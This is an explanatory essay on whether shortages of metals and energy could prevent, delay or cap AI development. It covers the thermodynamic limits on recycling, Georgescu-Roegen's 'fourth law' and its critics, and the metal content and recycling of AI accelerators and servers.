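# Could resource scarcity prevent the development of AI?

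## The argument and what it assumes

Resource scarcity is a shortage of materials or energy that people need. Artificial intelligence (AI) has large physical needs. Companies train and run AI systems in data centres, which hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Manufacturers make the chips from highly purified silicon and small amounts of many metals, and much of the electricity that data centres use still comes from coal and natural gas. People mine metals and burn these fuels far faster than geological processes replace them, which raises the question of whether a shortage could one day stop AI development.

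Most writers on long-term risks to humanity who have considered the question have answered no. They usually argue that used metal stays on Earth and can be recycled, and that sunlight, wind and falling water will keep supplying energy after fossil fuels run out. A minority think the others underestimate how hard recycling is and how much solar panels and wind turbines depend on fossil fuels.

### The premises

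Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Using matter does not destroy it.
2. Given enough energy, people can recover matter that has become mixed or scattered.
3. Solar, wind and hydroelectric power will persist.
4. Recovered matter and renewable energy suffice to make and run the computers that AI needs.
5. Scarcity does not stop AI by some indirect route, for example by ruining the chip industry or causing a war.

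If all five are true, scarcity will not prevent AI development.

Premise 1 is almost exactly right for metals. Manufacturing and wear rearrange atoms without turning one element into another, and the main exceptions are nuclear reactions, such as the splitting of uranium in a reactor. But the premise doesn't rule out a shortage of fuel. When a power station burns coal, the carbon survives as carbon dioxide, but the energy that made the coal useful ends up as low-temperature heat that nobody can use. So the argument needs a separate premise about energy.

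Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "given enough energy". Thermodynamics allows any mixture to be separated with some minimum amount of work, but real processes need much more than the minimum, and someone must first collect the scrap. Current practice falls far short of what is possible. *The dynamism of metal extraction and use*, a review of metal supply and demand, describes the end-of-life recycling rates of many metals as "low to dismal". Optimists sometimes infer too quickly that people will recover what they could recover. *Why don’t many effective altruists work on natural resource scarcity?*, an essay from effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), notes that people can re-extract most minerals from the products that contain them, and infers that minerals never really run out. That follows only if people actually extract them, at a price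 buyers will pay.

Premise 3 is the safest of the five as a claim about sunlight. It is less safe as a claim about solar power, because panels wear out within decades and replacing them takes metals, glass and high-temperature heat. The premises about recovery and energy therefore depend on each other. People need energy to recover materials, and they need some of those materials to build the machines that capture energy. This cycle can continue only if the machines deliver comfortably more energy than people use to build and replace them.

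Premise 4 is about both the quantity and the quality of resources. Chips need extremely pure materials, and data centres need power at night and in calm weather, so sunlight and scrap might not meet these needs even if the average supply is large.

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because it rules out an open-ended list of possibilities. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) suggested in *Existential Risks* that survivors of some other catastrophe might fail to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most easily exploitable coal, oil and minerals.

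### Stocks, flows and bottlenecks

Earth is nearly closed to matter. Meteorites and dust add tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and a comparable mass of gas escapes from the top of the atmosphere, but both are negligible compared with the planet's mass of about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes. The amount of copper on Earth, for example, is effectively fixed. Energy arrives continuously as sunlight, and the planet radiates about as much back to space as heat. Matter can be reused repeatedly, but energy does its useful work as it passes through once, so a recycling economy needs a constant supply of energy from outside.

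This is the difference between a stock and a flow. A stock is a fixed amount that shrinks as people use it, such as the oil in a field or the copper in a deposit. A flow arrives at a limited rate, but using it today leaves just as much for tomorrow. Forecasts of decline can depend heavily on which of the two a modeller includes. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, projected an end to economic growth. In *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a discussion on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI), one commenter objected that the study's scenarios allow people to use non-renewable resources more efficiently but never to replace them with renewable ones. If a model gives people only stocks to live on, decline is inevitable and greater efficiency can only delay it.

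Flows also have a weakness, because nobody can speed them up. An oil company can pump a field faster in an emergency, but a solar farm can't increase the sunlight that falls on its panels.

Shortages also come in two kinds, which news reports often confuse. Depletion uses up a stock, so what remains is poorer or harder to reach. In a supply bottleneck, the material is still plentiful, but there are too few mines or factories, new ones take too long to build, or a government restricts trade. The standard example of a bottleneck is rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in electric motors and other products. Ore was not scarce, but according to *The Future Demand and Supply of Critical Minerals*, China had 95% of the world's production capacity by 2010. Other countries, notably the United States, responded by producing more, and within a decade China's share fell to about 60%.

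The processing of mined materials into finished products remains more concentrated than mining, especially in China. High prices tend to relieve a bottleneck by funding new mines and plants, although this takes years and may not fully relieve it. A bottleneck could therefore plausibly delay AI development but is unlikely to stop it permanently. When rich ores are depleted, high prices make poorer ores worth mining but do not bring the rich ones back.

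### What scarcity would have to stop

"AI development" can mean building a given level of AI for the first time, continuing to expand AI, or running and replacing existing hardware. Scarcity could prevent AI (stop it permanently), delay it, or cap it (limit how large it grows). Much of the disagreement comes from people considering different combinations of these meanings and effects.

Building a given level of AI for the first time takes a finite number of chips and a finite amount of electricity over a few years. A later shortage could take the machines away, but it couldn't undo the achievement. Scarcity can therefore prevent a level of AI from being developed only if it comes beforehand, and developers have already reached several important levels. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November AI helped to prove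 the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Developers have not yet built AI that can do the whole of a researcher's job, or virtually all human cognitive work (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), without human help. OpenAI, a leading developer, said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if that date slips by ten years, the exhaustion of a metal looks too slow to prevent it, though a bottleneck in chips or electricity could still matter a lot.

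Scarcity is more likely to limit AI's expansion than its upkeep. Perfect recycling recovers only the material that went in, so it can replace a data centre but not add a second one, and the metal in a working server can't be used in another until someone retires the first. Growth needs freshly mined material or designs that do more computing with less of it. It also needs more energy each year, and an energy flow has a maximum rate. Someone could therefore accept the five premises and the conclusion and still expect AI to level off at some size.

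Keeping existing hardware running takes far less material each year, but the need never ends, and small losses add up. If recyclers recover 90% of some metal each time the hardware is replaced, about 35% of the original metal is left after ten replacements. At a recovery rate of 50%, less than a thousandth is left. Fresh mining can make up the difference, and at 90% recovery only a small amount is needed. Without mining, recycling can keep the computers going only if recovery rates are very close to 100%. *The dynamism of metal extraction and use* notes that owners of long-lived equipment such as turbine generators need the same set of materials for repairs over several decades.

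### The case for and against, since 2010

By 2010 both sides had stated most of their case. In *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), also on LessWrong, a commenter called multifoliaterose doubted that badly designed superhuman AI was a greater danger than world war or a shortage of natural resources. The commenter wrote that if people ran out of a source of electricity too fast to find a substitute, or ran out of one of the materials in computers, society might fall back to a preindustrial state and never advance again.

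Strange7 disagreed, arguing that when one source of electricity becomes scarce, its price rises and people switch to alternatives. Energy ultimately comes from the sun or decaying isotopes, neither of which will run out in the next thousand years. Chips are made of doped silicon (silicon with traces of other elements that control how it conducts), and there is no shortage of sand. Strange7 granted that purification is the hard part, but said people have been finding clever ways to purify things since the days of alchemy.

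The remark about sand is correct, but silicon was never the resource most likely to run short. The remark about prices is more important but incomplete, because a rising price makes people look for a substitute without guaranteeing that they will find one in time or that it will be as cheap as the original used to be.

khafra, another commenter, went for that gap. The objection rests on energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. As EROI falls, getting energy uses up more of the energy itself and leaves less for everything else. khafra accepted that substitutes for oil exist in theory, but doubted that the shrinking surplus would be enough to rebuild the world's infrastructure while also feeding people, let alone to fund AI research with no immediate payoff. When timtyler pointed to abundant coal and eventual fusion power, khafra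 replied that coal holds about 24 megajoules per kilogram against 44 for gasoline, that turning it into liquid fuel is expensive and wasteful, and that fusion had been twenty years away since 1960. JoshuaZ shared the doubts about fusion but thought fission, solar, wind and tidal power would be enough between them.

khafra's conclusion was subtler than "no oil, no AI". The fear was of a delay so long that some other catastrophe would arrive before superintelligence did. In that case the line between delaying AI and preventing it more or less disappears.

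Events since then have gone against khafra's timetable. In 2010 khafra put renewables at roughly 0.3% of world power generation and expected a gap between 2015 and 2060 in which societies would try to build renewable infrastructure out of a dwindling energy supply. More than a decade into that period, a commenter in the later LessWrong discussion reported that the world had added 632 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, all but 47 of them renewable. Khafra's expectation about AI research also looks less plausible now, because more than a billion people use AI and an economy short of energy would have commercial reasons to keep data centres running. The underlying mechanism is still possible, since most of khafra's period lies ahead and new solar capacity does not by itself power ships and mining trucks.

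Prices are the optimists' favourite evidence, but that evidence is more mixed than people tend to remember. *Why don’t many effective altruists work on natural resource scarcity?* recounts a bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich over whether five metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990. Simon, the optimist, won on all five, but a later analysis of more commodities and more periods found that Ehrlich would have won around 60% of possible bets. The essay concludes that there is no strong reason to expect resources to become much scarcer or much more plentiful. One reader objected that people use the most accessible resources first, so each switch tends to be to something harder to get, and that the technical progress which makes up for this itself depends on a healthy economy. The reader thought the whole system could be a "house of cards". The author replied that progress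 keeps making the harder resources accessible. That may well be true on average, but the objection was about several failures happening together, and average progress is little evidence against that. The objection bears mainly on premise 5.

The philosopher Toby Ord briefly discussed resource scarcity in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's future. He expected that if certain metals ran short, markets would slow consumption, encourage recycling and develop alternatives. He allowed for one possible exception, a material nobody has yet identified that is rare, essential, irreplaceable and difficult to recycle. These conditions are a useful test because a material must meet all four, and most fail at least one. However, Ord was asking about humanity's long-term potential, and a shortage that delayed AI by thirty years would hardly affect that potential.

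A respondent on the Effective Altruism Forum relied on timing instead, expecting people to recycle metals efficiently for long enough that AGI or advanced nanotechnology would arrive before depletion became a problem. This claim is less ambitious than the five premises and much easier to defend, since supplies need to last only until AGI arrives and mines will keep producing in the meantime. But it covers only building the first AGI. Extending it to keeping AI running for centuries afterwards requires the further assumption that AGI would solve the resource problem.

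The fullest statement of the opposing case is *The great energy descent (short version)* (2022), an essay on the same forum. It accepts that a great deal of fuel and ore will stay in the ground but argues that they will become less affordable each year. Every step of making solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear plants uses oil, coal and gas. Poorer ores take more energy to mine, and the machines that would supply that energy need more metal, so a shortage of one could worsen a shortage of the other. Replacement is also slow, since opening a mine takes 7 to 15 years and a whole energy transition usually takes 50 to 70. The author puts the chance of a decline in available energy over the coming decades above 85%, but writes only that in "some scenarios" the decline could prevent the development of AI.

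The essay also reports a disagreement close to the central question. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people through global catastrophes, thinks that once a solution is on the market, the enormous economic incentive will lead companies to scale it up in time. The author thinks investment will hit a ceiling because customers can pay only so much for energy. Some studies find that a recession follows when energy spending reaches about 10% of GDP, and mines and smelters are hard to finance in a recession. Both could be right about different speeds of decline. Companies have time to respond to the incentive if energy prices rise slowly, but after a sudden jump a recession may start before the new plants are built.

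The person who opened the later LessWrong discussion asked for a probability that energy decline would seriously delay or end AI development, and nobody gave one. In the most detailed reply, a commenter considered whether people can in principle replace fossil fuels and whether they will manage the change skilfully enough. The commenter answered the first question "trivially yes", putting the world's solar resource at about 170,000 terawatts, wind at 424 and geothermal heat at 47, against human energy use of under 20. The solar figure is roughly all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so most of it can't be captured, but a thousandth of it would still cover present use several times over. The commenter did not know the answer to the second question, and said that a grid running entirely on renewables would for now be unrealistically hard and expensive in places without plenty of hydroelectric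 or geothermal power. The commenter added that the long queue for a grid connection was what generally held up new solar and wind installations.

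## The energy needed to separate mixed matter

The argument's second premise is that people can recover mixed or scattered matter if they have enough energy. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, sets a minimum for the energy required, which is low for most materials. Real separation plants need far more. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that no amount of energy could make recycling complete.

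### Entropy of mixing

A box has a wall down the middle, with one mole (about 6 × 10²³ particles) of nitrogen on the left and one mole of argon on the right, both at room temperature and the same pressure. If someone pulls out the wall, the gases mix, and they never unmix by themselves. The laws of motion allow them to unmix, but there are vastly more ways for the molecules to be spread through the whole box than for each gas to be back in its own half, so random motion almost never produces a separated arrangement.

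Entropy measures this. The change in a material's entropy is the heat it absorbs divided by its absolute temperature, if the process is reversible, meaning free of friction and similar losses. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy can't fall in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings.

The definition seems useless for the box, because no heat flows when the gases mix. But entropy depends only on the state of the gases, as Lozada (2004) explains in *Entropy and the Economic Process*, so one can calculate the change along any reversible route between the same two states. The easiest route to picture runs backwards. Suppose a piston lets argon through but blocks nitrogen, and someone pushes it very slowly until all the nitrogen is back in its half. For an ideal gas, whose molecules ignore each other, the work per mole is

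W = RT ln(volume before compression ÷ volume after)

where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln is the natural logarithm. The economist Kozo Mayumi, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, works through the same compression for a single gas. All the work leaves the gas as heat, so the gas's entropy falls by R ln(volume ratio), which must be the amount that spreading out had added. In the box each gas had doubled its volume. Unmixing them at 25 °C therefore takes at least RT ln 2, or about 1.7 kilojoules (kJ), per mole of gas.

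The popular description of entropy as disorder is a poor guide to recycling. *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-Constrained Economic Growth* (Lozada, 2016) gives a counterexample from metal smelting. Molten slag and matte (the part that contains the metal) separate spontaneously, so entropy rises while the materials become more orderly and more useful. Some mixtures separate without added energy because their materials repel each other or react. The formulas below are for ideal mixtures, in which neither happens.

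### The minimum work

In a mixture of several substances, let x be the fraction of the particles that belong to one of them. Before mixing, at the same pressure, that substance filled a fraction x of the final volume, so putting it back means compressing it by a factor of 1/x. Adding up all the substances gives the minimum separation work per mole of mixture:

W = −RT Σ x ln x

The minus sign makes the result positive, since the logarithm of a fraction is negative. For two substances, the work is greatest when they are present in equal amounts, and it is tiny for a nearly pure material. Removing every foreign atom from silicon that contains one per million takes at least 0.04 joules per mole (28 grams) of silicon. So in principle, reaching the extreme purity that chips need takes almost no energy, however much energy a factory uses to do it.

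Recyclers and miners more often want a little of one substance from a very large reservoir, such as the air or the sea. Taking it out barely changes the concentration, and the minimum per mole of the wanted substance is

W = RT ln(1/x)

At 25 °C, each tenfold dilution adds 5.7 kJ per mole. The amount of mixture that someone has to process grows much faster:

| Concentration | Minimum work per mole extracted | Moles of mixture containing one mole |
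|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.7 kJ | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 kJ | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 34 kJ | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 51 kJ | 1,000,000,000 |

If the reservoir is small, extraction thins what remains, and each further atom costs more than the one before. The formula rises without limit as x approaches zero, which might suggest that complete extraction would take infinite energy. It wouldn't, because the number of atoms left shrinks much faster than the cost of each one rises. Summing the cost from the first atom to the last gives, for a dilute mixture, an average of

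W = RT [ln(1/x) + 1]

per mole extracted. Taking all of a substance therefore costs, on average, only 2.5 kJ per mole more than the first small amount does.

### Helium from air

Chipmakers use helium for cooling, and air contains about 5.24 parts per million of it. The natural logarithm of 1/0.00000524 is about 12.16 and RT at 25 °C is about 2.48 kJ per mole, so extracting helium from the open air takes at least 30 kJ per mole. A mole of helium weighs 4 grams, so the minimum is about 7.5 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, roughly a sixth of the energy in a kilogram of gasoline.

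Removing every helium atom from a sealed tank of air would take an average of about 33 kJ per mole of helium. In a tank holding one mole of air, about 24 litres, removing the last atom would take about four and a half times as much energy as removing the first.

The figure per kilogram is high because helium is light. Copper atoms are about sixteen times heavier, so the minimum energy needed to separate copper from an ideal mixture at one part per million is about 0.5 MJ per kilogram.

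### Why real processes need far more

Helium producers nevertheless get their helium from natural gas fields, where it is hundreds or thousands of times more concentrated than in air. They do this because a kilogram of helium is spread through about 1,400 tonnes of air (last column of the table), and a plant would have to process all of it. Just doubling the pressure of that much air takes at least 82,000 MJ, about 11,000 times the minimum separation work. An ideal plant would recover nearly all of this energy when the air expanded again, but a plant that recovered 90% would still use more than a thousand times the minimum.

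This is the main reason that the thermodynamic minimum is a poor forecast of the energy actually needed to extract dilute materials. The minimum rises with the logarithm of the dilution, but the work of pumping, heating, crushing or dissolving rises roughly in proportion to the dilution itself. Extracting several products from the same material greatly reduces the work needed for each. Neon makes up only 18 parts per million of air, but companies extract it commercially because they already liquefy air to sell the oxygen and nitrogen.

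Faster separation also generally wastes more energy. The piston in the ideal calculation moves infinitely slowly, but a real one must push harder than the gas pushes back, and the extra work becomes heat.

Many discarded metals have corroded or reacted, so recovering them takes work to break the compound as well as to unmix it. For copper oxide, breaking the compound takes about 130 kJ per mole according to standard chemical tables, nearly four times the work of unmixing at one part per million. Lozada objects to turning such numbers into a minimum requirement for coal or electricity, because sulphuric acid dissolves copper oxide spontaneously, and burning copper sulphide yields copper and releases energy. He is right that no particular fuel is essential, but making the acid takes resources, and his reaction leaves the copper dissolved in the acid. Turning it into metal takes electricity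 or another metal, such as iron, that dissolves in its place.

For this reason it is better to state the minimum as exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work in a given environment. Reactive chemicals, fuels, electricity and sunlight all contain exergy. The warm air around a factory contains a lot of energy but almost no exergy.

For solid objects, the minimum is almost useless as a guide to the energy actually needed. Sorting a mixture of half a million steel screws and half a million brass ones takes a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This is so small because the entropy of mixing depends on the number of separate items, and a million is tiny compared with the number of atoms in a single screw. Almost all the energy goes into finding, lifting and identifying each screw, and the amount depends on the sorter's equipment and how widely the screws are scattered.

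### Georgescu-Roegen's fourth law

Georgescu-Roegen (1906–1994) was a founder of ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the physical environment. He worried about matter rather than energy. He held that useful matter inevitably becomes unavailable in a closed system such as the Earth, which exchanges energy but almost no matter with its surroundings, and that complete recycling is therefore impossible. He called this the fourth law of thermodynamics. He called the opposing view, that people can recycle everything if they have enough energy, "the energetic dogma". That view is nearly the same as the argument's second premise.

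He argued mostly from everyday wear. Mayumi quotes a passage in which he lists rubbing, cracking, clogged pipes, metal fatigue and evaporation, and says that matter is constantly "scattered to the four corners of the world". Jakimowicz defends the law in *The Material Entropy and the Fourth Law of Thermodynamics* (2023) with the example of tyre dust. Scrap metal and broken glass can still be collected, but nobody will live long enough to gather the dust from every road. Jakimowicz also cites an old estimate that only 60% of the iron made in the United States between 1870 and 1950 was still in circulation at the end. That loss is substantial, but iron ore was cheap then and people had little reason to prevent it.

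Georgescu-Roegen also doubted that suitable devices existed. Chemists knew how to unmix gases reversibly in theory, using walls that let one gas through and stop the others, but he wrote in 1982 that nobody had thought of a similar device for liquids or solids. His claim was too strong for liquids, since reverse osmosis plants were already pushing seawater through membranes that hold back the salt. It is more reasonable for solids, because each material needs its own sequence of steps.

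Separating mixed matter takes forever only if it is done with the least possible work, and a plant that uses more work can finish sooner. The infinite time needed for ideal separation therefore does not show, as Jakimowicz concludes following Mayumi, that any real recycling process must stop before it is complete.

If each pass through a machine captures 90% of what remains, about 24 passes are enough to get from a mole of atoms down to the last one. This works for a mixture already in a tank. If the material is dust spread over a continent, collecting it is the slow part, and the worry about time is reasonable.

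Georgescu-Roegen probably meant his claim as a law of physics rather than a practical limit. He worded it universally and, like the older laws of thermodynamics, it rules out a type of perpetual motion, in this case a closed system that does work forever at a constant rate. However, he conceded that a formula for the entropy of bulk matter "seems impossible at this stage", which is an odd gap in a law of thermodynamics. An Italian obituary, Altronovecento's *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*, describes him as joking when he gave his slogan "Matter matters, too" an exalted rank, but that is weak evidence because it rests on one adverb.

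It fails as a law of physics, and Mayumi, who shared his teacher's concern, explains why. The ideal textbook heat engine is a closed system. It repeatedly takes in heat from something hot, gives some of it to something cold and does work, without exchanging any matter. Mayumi compares the Earth to a huge engine of this kind, with the sun as the hot body and outer space as the cold one. Winds and rivers have been doing work on this nearly closed planet for billions of years.

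Mayumi also denies that "material entropy" is entropy in the physicist's sense. One of Georgescu-Roegen's favourite examples was a broken string of pearls, and several Japanese physicists and engineers had pointed out that scattering the pearls does not raise their physical entropy. (Strictly, it does raise it, but only by about as little as mixing the screws does.) How unavailable the pearls have become depends on the available technology, on what people value and on what other resources they have, all of which are economic facts that change.

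The economist Paul Samuelson defended the law more vigorously, calling it a "good-sense certainty" because perpetual motion would be possible only with total recycling of useful copper, gold and helium. Huesemann, in *The Limits to Technological Solutions*, also treats the impossibility of 100% recycling as a fact. Samuelson's argument would be strong if the Earth were isolated, but the Earth receives sunlight, so recycling every atom of copper would no more be perpetual motion than a watermill is.

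Jakimowicz offers the most elaborate recent defence. He traces the law to the physicist Mark Zemansky, who described friction as the obstacle to a machine that runs forever, and argues that friction requires a law beyond the first and second. But friction turns work into heat, which the second law already covers. Zemansky was writing about lost work, which doesn't by itself imply that lost matter can't be recovered. Jakimowicz also sets out Georgescu-Roegen's table of the flows between sectors of an economy. In the table, every sector, including recycling, releases some dissipated matter that no sector can take back, so the economy needs fresh matter indefinitely. Georgescu-Roegen assumed that dissipated matter is beyond recovery when he drew up the table, so the table can't be evidence for it.

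### A steady state with losses

The main replies appeared in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Bianciardi, Tiezzi and Ulgiati (1993), in *Complete recycling of matter in the frameworks of physics*, examined whether physics allows complete recycling. A further exchange, *The 'recycle of matter' debate* (1996), had the subtitle "physical principles versus practical impossibility", which fairly describes the disagreement. The physicist Robert Ayres later cited the 1993 paper in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (2005) to support the view that scarce metals such as platinum could be recycled without limit, given an adequate flow of exergy.

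In *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, Ayres (1999) found that the second law does not rule out total recycling, but that a stable recycling system needs exergy from outside and a large stockpile of inactive material.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, restoring mixed and worn materials requires exergy. Restoring them lowers their entropy, so the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. Sunlight can supply this exergy.

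Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy has 1 million tonnes of a metal in use and that 5% of it, or 50,000 tonnes, wears away or gets thrown out each year. All of this goes into an inactive stock made up of landfills, slag heaps, soil and sediment. This stock is hard to work with, so people recover only 0.1% of it a year.

At first the inactive stock is small, so people recover almost nothing from it and miners must replace nearly all the losses. As the stock grows, recovering 0.1% of it each year yields more metal. When it reaches 50 million tonnes, people recover 50,000 tonnes a year, which equals the annual losses. The economy then needs no new ore, even though 99.9% of the discarded metal goes unrecovered each year.

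The previous section calculated that 90% recovery leaves 35% of a metal after ten replacements, assuming that whatever recyclers missed was gone for good. In Ayres's system, the missed metal is still on Earth, and recyclers can try again to recover it. Complete recycling in this sense requires only that recovery from the whole inactive stock keep pace with the losses, even if no single attempt ever recovers everything.

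Keeping 1 million tonnes in use this way requires mining 51 million tonnes. If the economy stopped mining before it had any stockpile, the metal in use would shrink to about 2% of the original amount and then stabilize. Recovering a larger share each year would reduce the stockpile needed, but it would take more exergy and equipment. A stockpile fifty times the amount in use is conceivable for an abundant metal such as iron, though it may be unnecessary, but there may not be enough accessible ore to build one for a rare metal.

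Nature offers some support. In *Industrial Metabolism* (1989), Ayres described the biosphere as a nearly perfect recycler of materials, and noted that it was not one when life began. Nitrogen is a good example because the atmosphere stores it. Phosphorus washes into the sea and settles on the ocean floor, and much of it returns to land only when geological movements lift up the seabed, so its cycle closes far too slowly to supply an industry.

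### Comparing human activity with sunlight

In *Entropy and economic processes*, Kåberger and Månsson (2001) considered the question at the scale of the whole planet. They rejected both the view that thermodynamics is irrelevant to economics and the view that it already limits recycling in practice. Their main evidence was a comparison of the entropy people produce with the entropy natural processes produce.

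A rough calculation reproduces the comparison. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, emitted by the Sun's surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and radiates the same power back to space as infrared at an average of about 255 kelvin. Dividing power by temperature gives an entropy flow of about 20 terawatts per kelvin in and 470 out, so the planet produces entropy at a rate of about 450 terawatts per kelvin. A proper treatment of radiation raises this by about a third. People use roughly 20 terawatts, which ends up as heat at around 288 kelvin and produces about 0.07 terawatts per kelvin, less than one six-thousandth of the planet's rate.

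Kåberger and Månsson found that the human contribution was also well within the range of natural variation. The sun's output, for instance, varies by about 0.1% over its eleven-year cycle, which changes the amount of sunlight Earth absorbs by about 120 terawatts, six times human energy use. Running recycling plants on sunlight also need not add much entropy. Sunlight that falls on bare ground turns into heat at once. If a solar panel catches some of it first, the energy can be used to separate metals before it becomes heat, so human entropy production partly replaces natural entropy production.

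This comparison is a good answer to the claim that industry is using up the planet's capacity to get rid of entropy. Lozada reached a similar conclusion in 2016. He modelled the total entropy increase left before the solar system runs down as an exhaustible resource, and concluded that the limit makes sense in theory but is probably too remote to constrain the economy. The comparison is a weaker answer to Georgescu-Roegen, because the entropy of scattered tyre dust or screws was tiny to begin with, and showing that the planet can easily absorb it doesn't make the dust or screws any easier to collect.

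### Time, wear and exergy

Much of the fourth law is still worth taking seriously as a practical claim. Recovery has to keep up with losses, and faster recovery takes more exergy. Metal in landfills can probably be recovered fast enough if people want it badly, but metal spread through soil and seawater at parts per billion may not be, because recovering one tonne could mean processing something like a billion tonnes of material.

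The equipment also wears out. Suppose that recovering a kilogram of copper wears away 200 grams of copper from pumps, cables and motors. The net gain is 800 grams, so delivering a full kilogram requires recovering 1.25 kilograms. If the wear reached a full kilogram, extra energy would not help, because the machines would lose as much copper as they recovered. This is the strongest version of Georgescu-Roegen's claim that matter counts separately from energy. Below a certain concentration, recovery wears away more copper than it yields, though better machines can lower that concentration. The worn-off copper also joins the inactive stock, so a steady state remains possible as long as recovering a kilogram wears away less than a kilogram.

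Mayumi reaches a related result with a model economy that tracks energy and replacement equipment. If recycling takes more of either and the other sectors stay as they are, less is left for the population. He judges the conditions for complete recycling "too formidable to satisfy in actuality". The trade-off is real, but his inequalities contain no measured quantities, so they can't establish how severe it is. If solar power were abundant and cheap, the population might hardly notice the loss. In 2005 Ayres raised a harder version of the problem, which is that solar panels, unlike plants, don't grow their own replacements and depend on mines, furnaces and factories. He thought nobody could estimate the overall efficiency of an industrial system that reproduced itself entirely from solar power.

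Ayres did share the pessimists' worry about the depletion of fossil fuels, mainly because he saw no plausible substitute for oil and coal as raw materials for chemicals, which would matter for the plastics in electronics. He seems to have been too gloomy, because chemists have known for more than a century how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, and can build more complex molecules from similar ingredients. This takes a lot of exergy, so it also depends on how much clean energy people have.

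These limits affect maintaining and expanding AI more than building it for the first time. Kåberger and Månsson advised building industry around the more abundant elements and recycling them with solar energy. Iron, aluminium and silicon fit that advice well. The scarce metals in chips are the difficult case, because the tiny amounts used are already thinly spread in the product and few of these metals have large stockpiles.

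## What AI hardware contains and how much is recovered

An AI accelerator, the type of card that does most of the computing in an AI data centre, is about 90% copper by weight. Its gold weighs about as much as two grains of rice. A good recycler recovers most of the copper and gold in the scrap it receives, but almost none of the rare earths, tantalum or gallium. Most of the world's discarded electronics never reach a documented recycler.

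### What a card and a server contain

Manufacturers rarely publish the composition of accelerators, so researchers have to take them apart. For *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues did this with an Nvidia A100, the most widely used card for training AI from its release in 2020 until late 2023. They separated the heatsink (the metal block that carries heat away), the circuit board, the main chip with its memory, and the voltage regulators. They ground up each part, heated it to 500 °C to burn off the plastic and dissolved the rest in acid. A spectrometer then identified the elements by the light they gave off in a hot plasma.

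*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) lists the 32 elements found in the hardware. For comparison, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives figures for a standard rack server, the kind that runs websites and databases.

| Material | A100 card (about 1.5 kg) | Standard server (15.8 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and its alloys | 45 g | 12,270 g |
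| Copper | 1,374 g | 1,000 g |
| Aluminium | 7 g | 1,420 g |
| Tin | 20 g | 60 g |
| Tungsten | not listed | 10 g |
| Gold | 0.04 g | 1.2 g |
| Tantalum | not listed | 0.3 g |
| Rare earths | not listed | 0.7–5 g |

The card also contains 13 grams of silicon, 11 of nickel, half a gram of silver and 0.2 grams of palladium.

AI servers often hold eight accelerators, and eight A100 accelerators contain about 11 kilograms of copper, eleven times as much as the whole standard server, but only a third of a gram of gold. Schön and colleagues could not list the exact materials in a complete AI server because the designs are secret. They expect it to contain more copper, aluminium and rare earths than a standard one because it needs heavier power connections, metal plates for liquid cooling, and magnets in the fans and pumps.

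About 95% of the card's copper is in the heatsink, which is unusually easy to recycle because it is 98% copper and comes off in one piece. Falk and colleagues attribute 80% of the depletion from making the card to the heatsink and 14% to the circuit board, using an index that weights each material by its scarcity. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) also attributes nearly all of a card's metal depletion to parts other than the chips.

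The A100 figures come from a single card, and some are odd. Nearly 70% of the gold was in the heatsink sample, although manufacturers use gold mainly on connectors and inside chip packages. The heatsink may have some plated surfaces, or the sample may have picked up gold from elsewhere. The list has no tantalum or gallium, although one of the acid treatments was meant to reveal them. About 4% of the circuit board and 8% of the voltage regulators was not identified. Carbon and oxygen probably make up most of that, but the rest could include some milligrams of other metals. It is therefore safer to conclude that the card contains very little tantalum or gallium than that it contains none.

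Older servers contain much more rare earth material. WeLOOP's *A Situational Analysis of a Circular Economy in the Data Centre Industry* (2020) quotes an inventory of a server with four hard disks. The server contained about 23 grams of rare earths, mostly neodymium in the disks' magnets, along with 9 grams of cobalt, 4 of antimony and 0.4 of palladium. Flash drives have no magnets, so servers contain less neodymium as flash drives replace hard disks. The inventory gives no figure for gallium, which data centres use mainly in the lasers of optical links and in some power electronics.

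These quantities are small next to what the world mines. Falk and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s. By their measurements, those cards contained 34 tonnes of copper and about 1 kilogram of gold. A million such cards would contain about 1,400 tonnes of copper, while mines produce more than 20 million tonnes a year. The cables, transformers and cooling equipment in a data centre contain far more copper than the accelerators, and manufacturing also wastes some metal. Even including these, reaching a given level of AI for the first time takes a trivial share of the world's metal.

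### From the rack to the shredder

Owners usually retire servers while they still work. The Nordic Council of Ministers found that owners use servers and storage equipment for less time than they technically could, especially in large data centres. Reuse is difficult because parts from different makers and models don't fit together, manufacturers stop updating the firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware), and owners don't trust the methods for deleting data. According to WeLOOP, buyers have little interest in a second-hand part without the latest firmware, because the parts of a system need matching versions.

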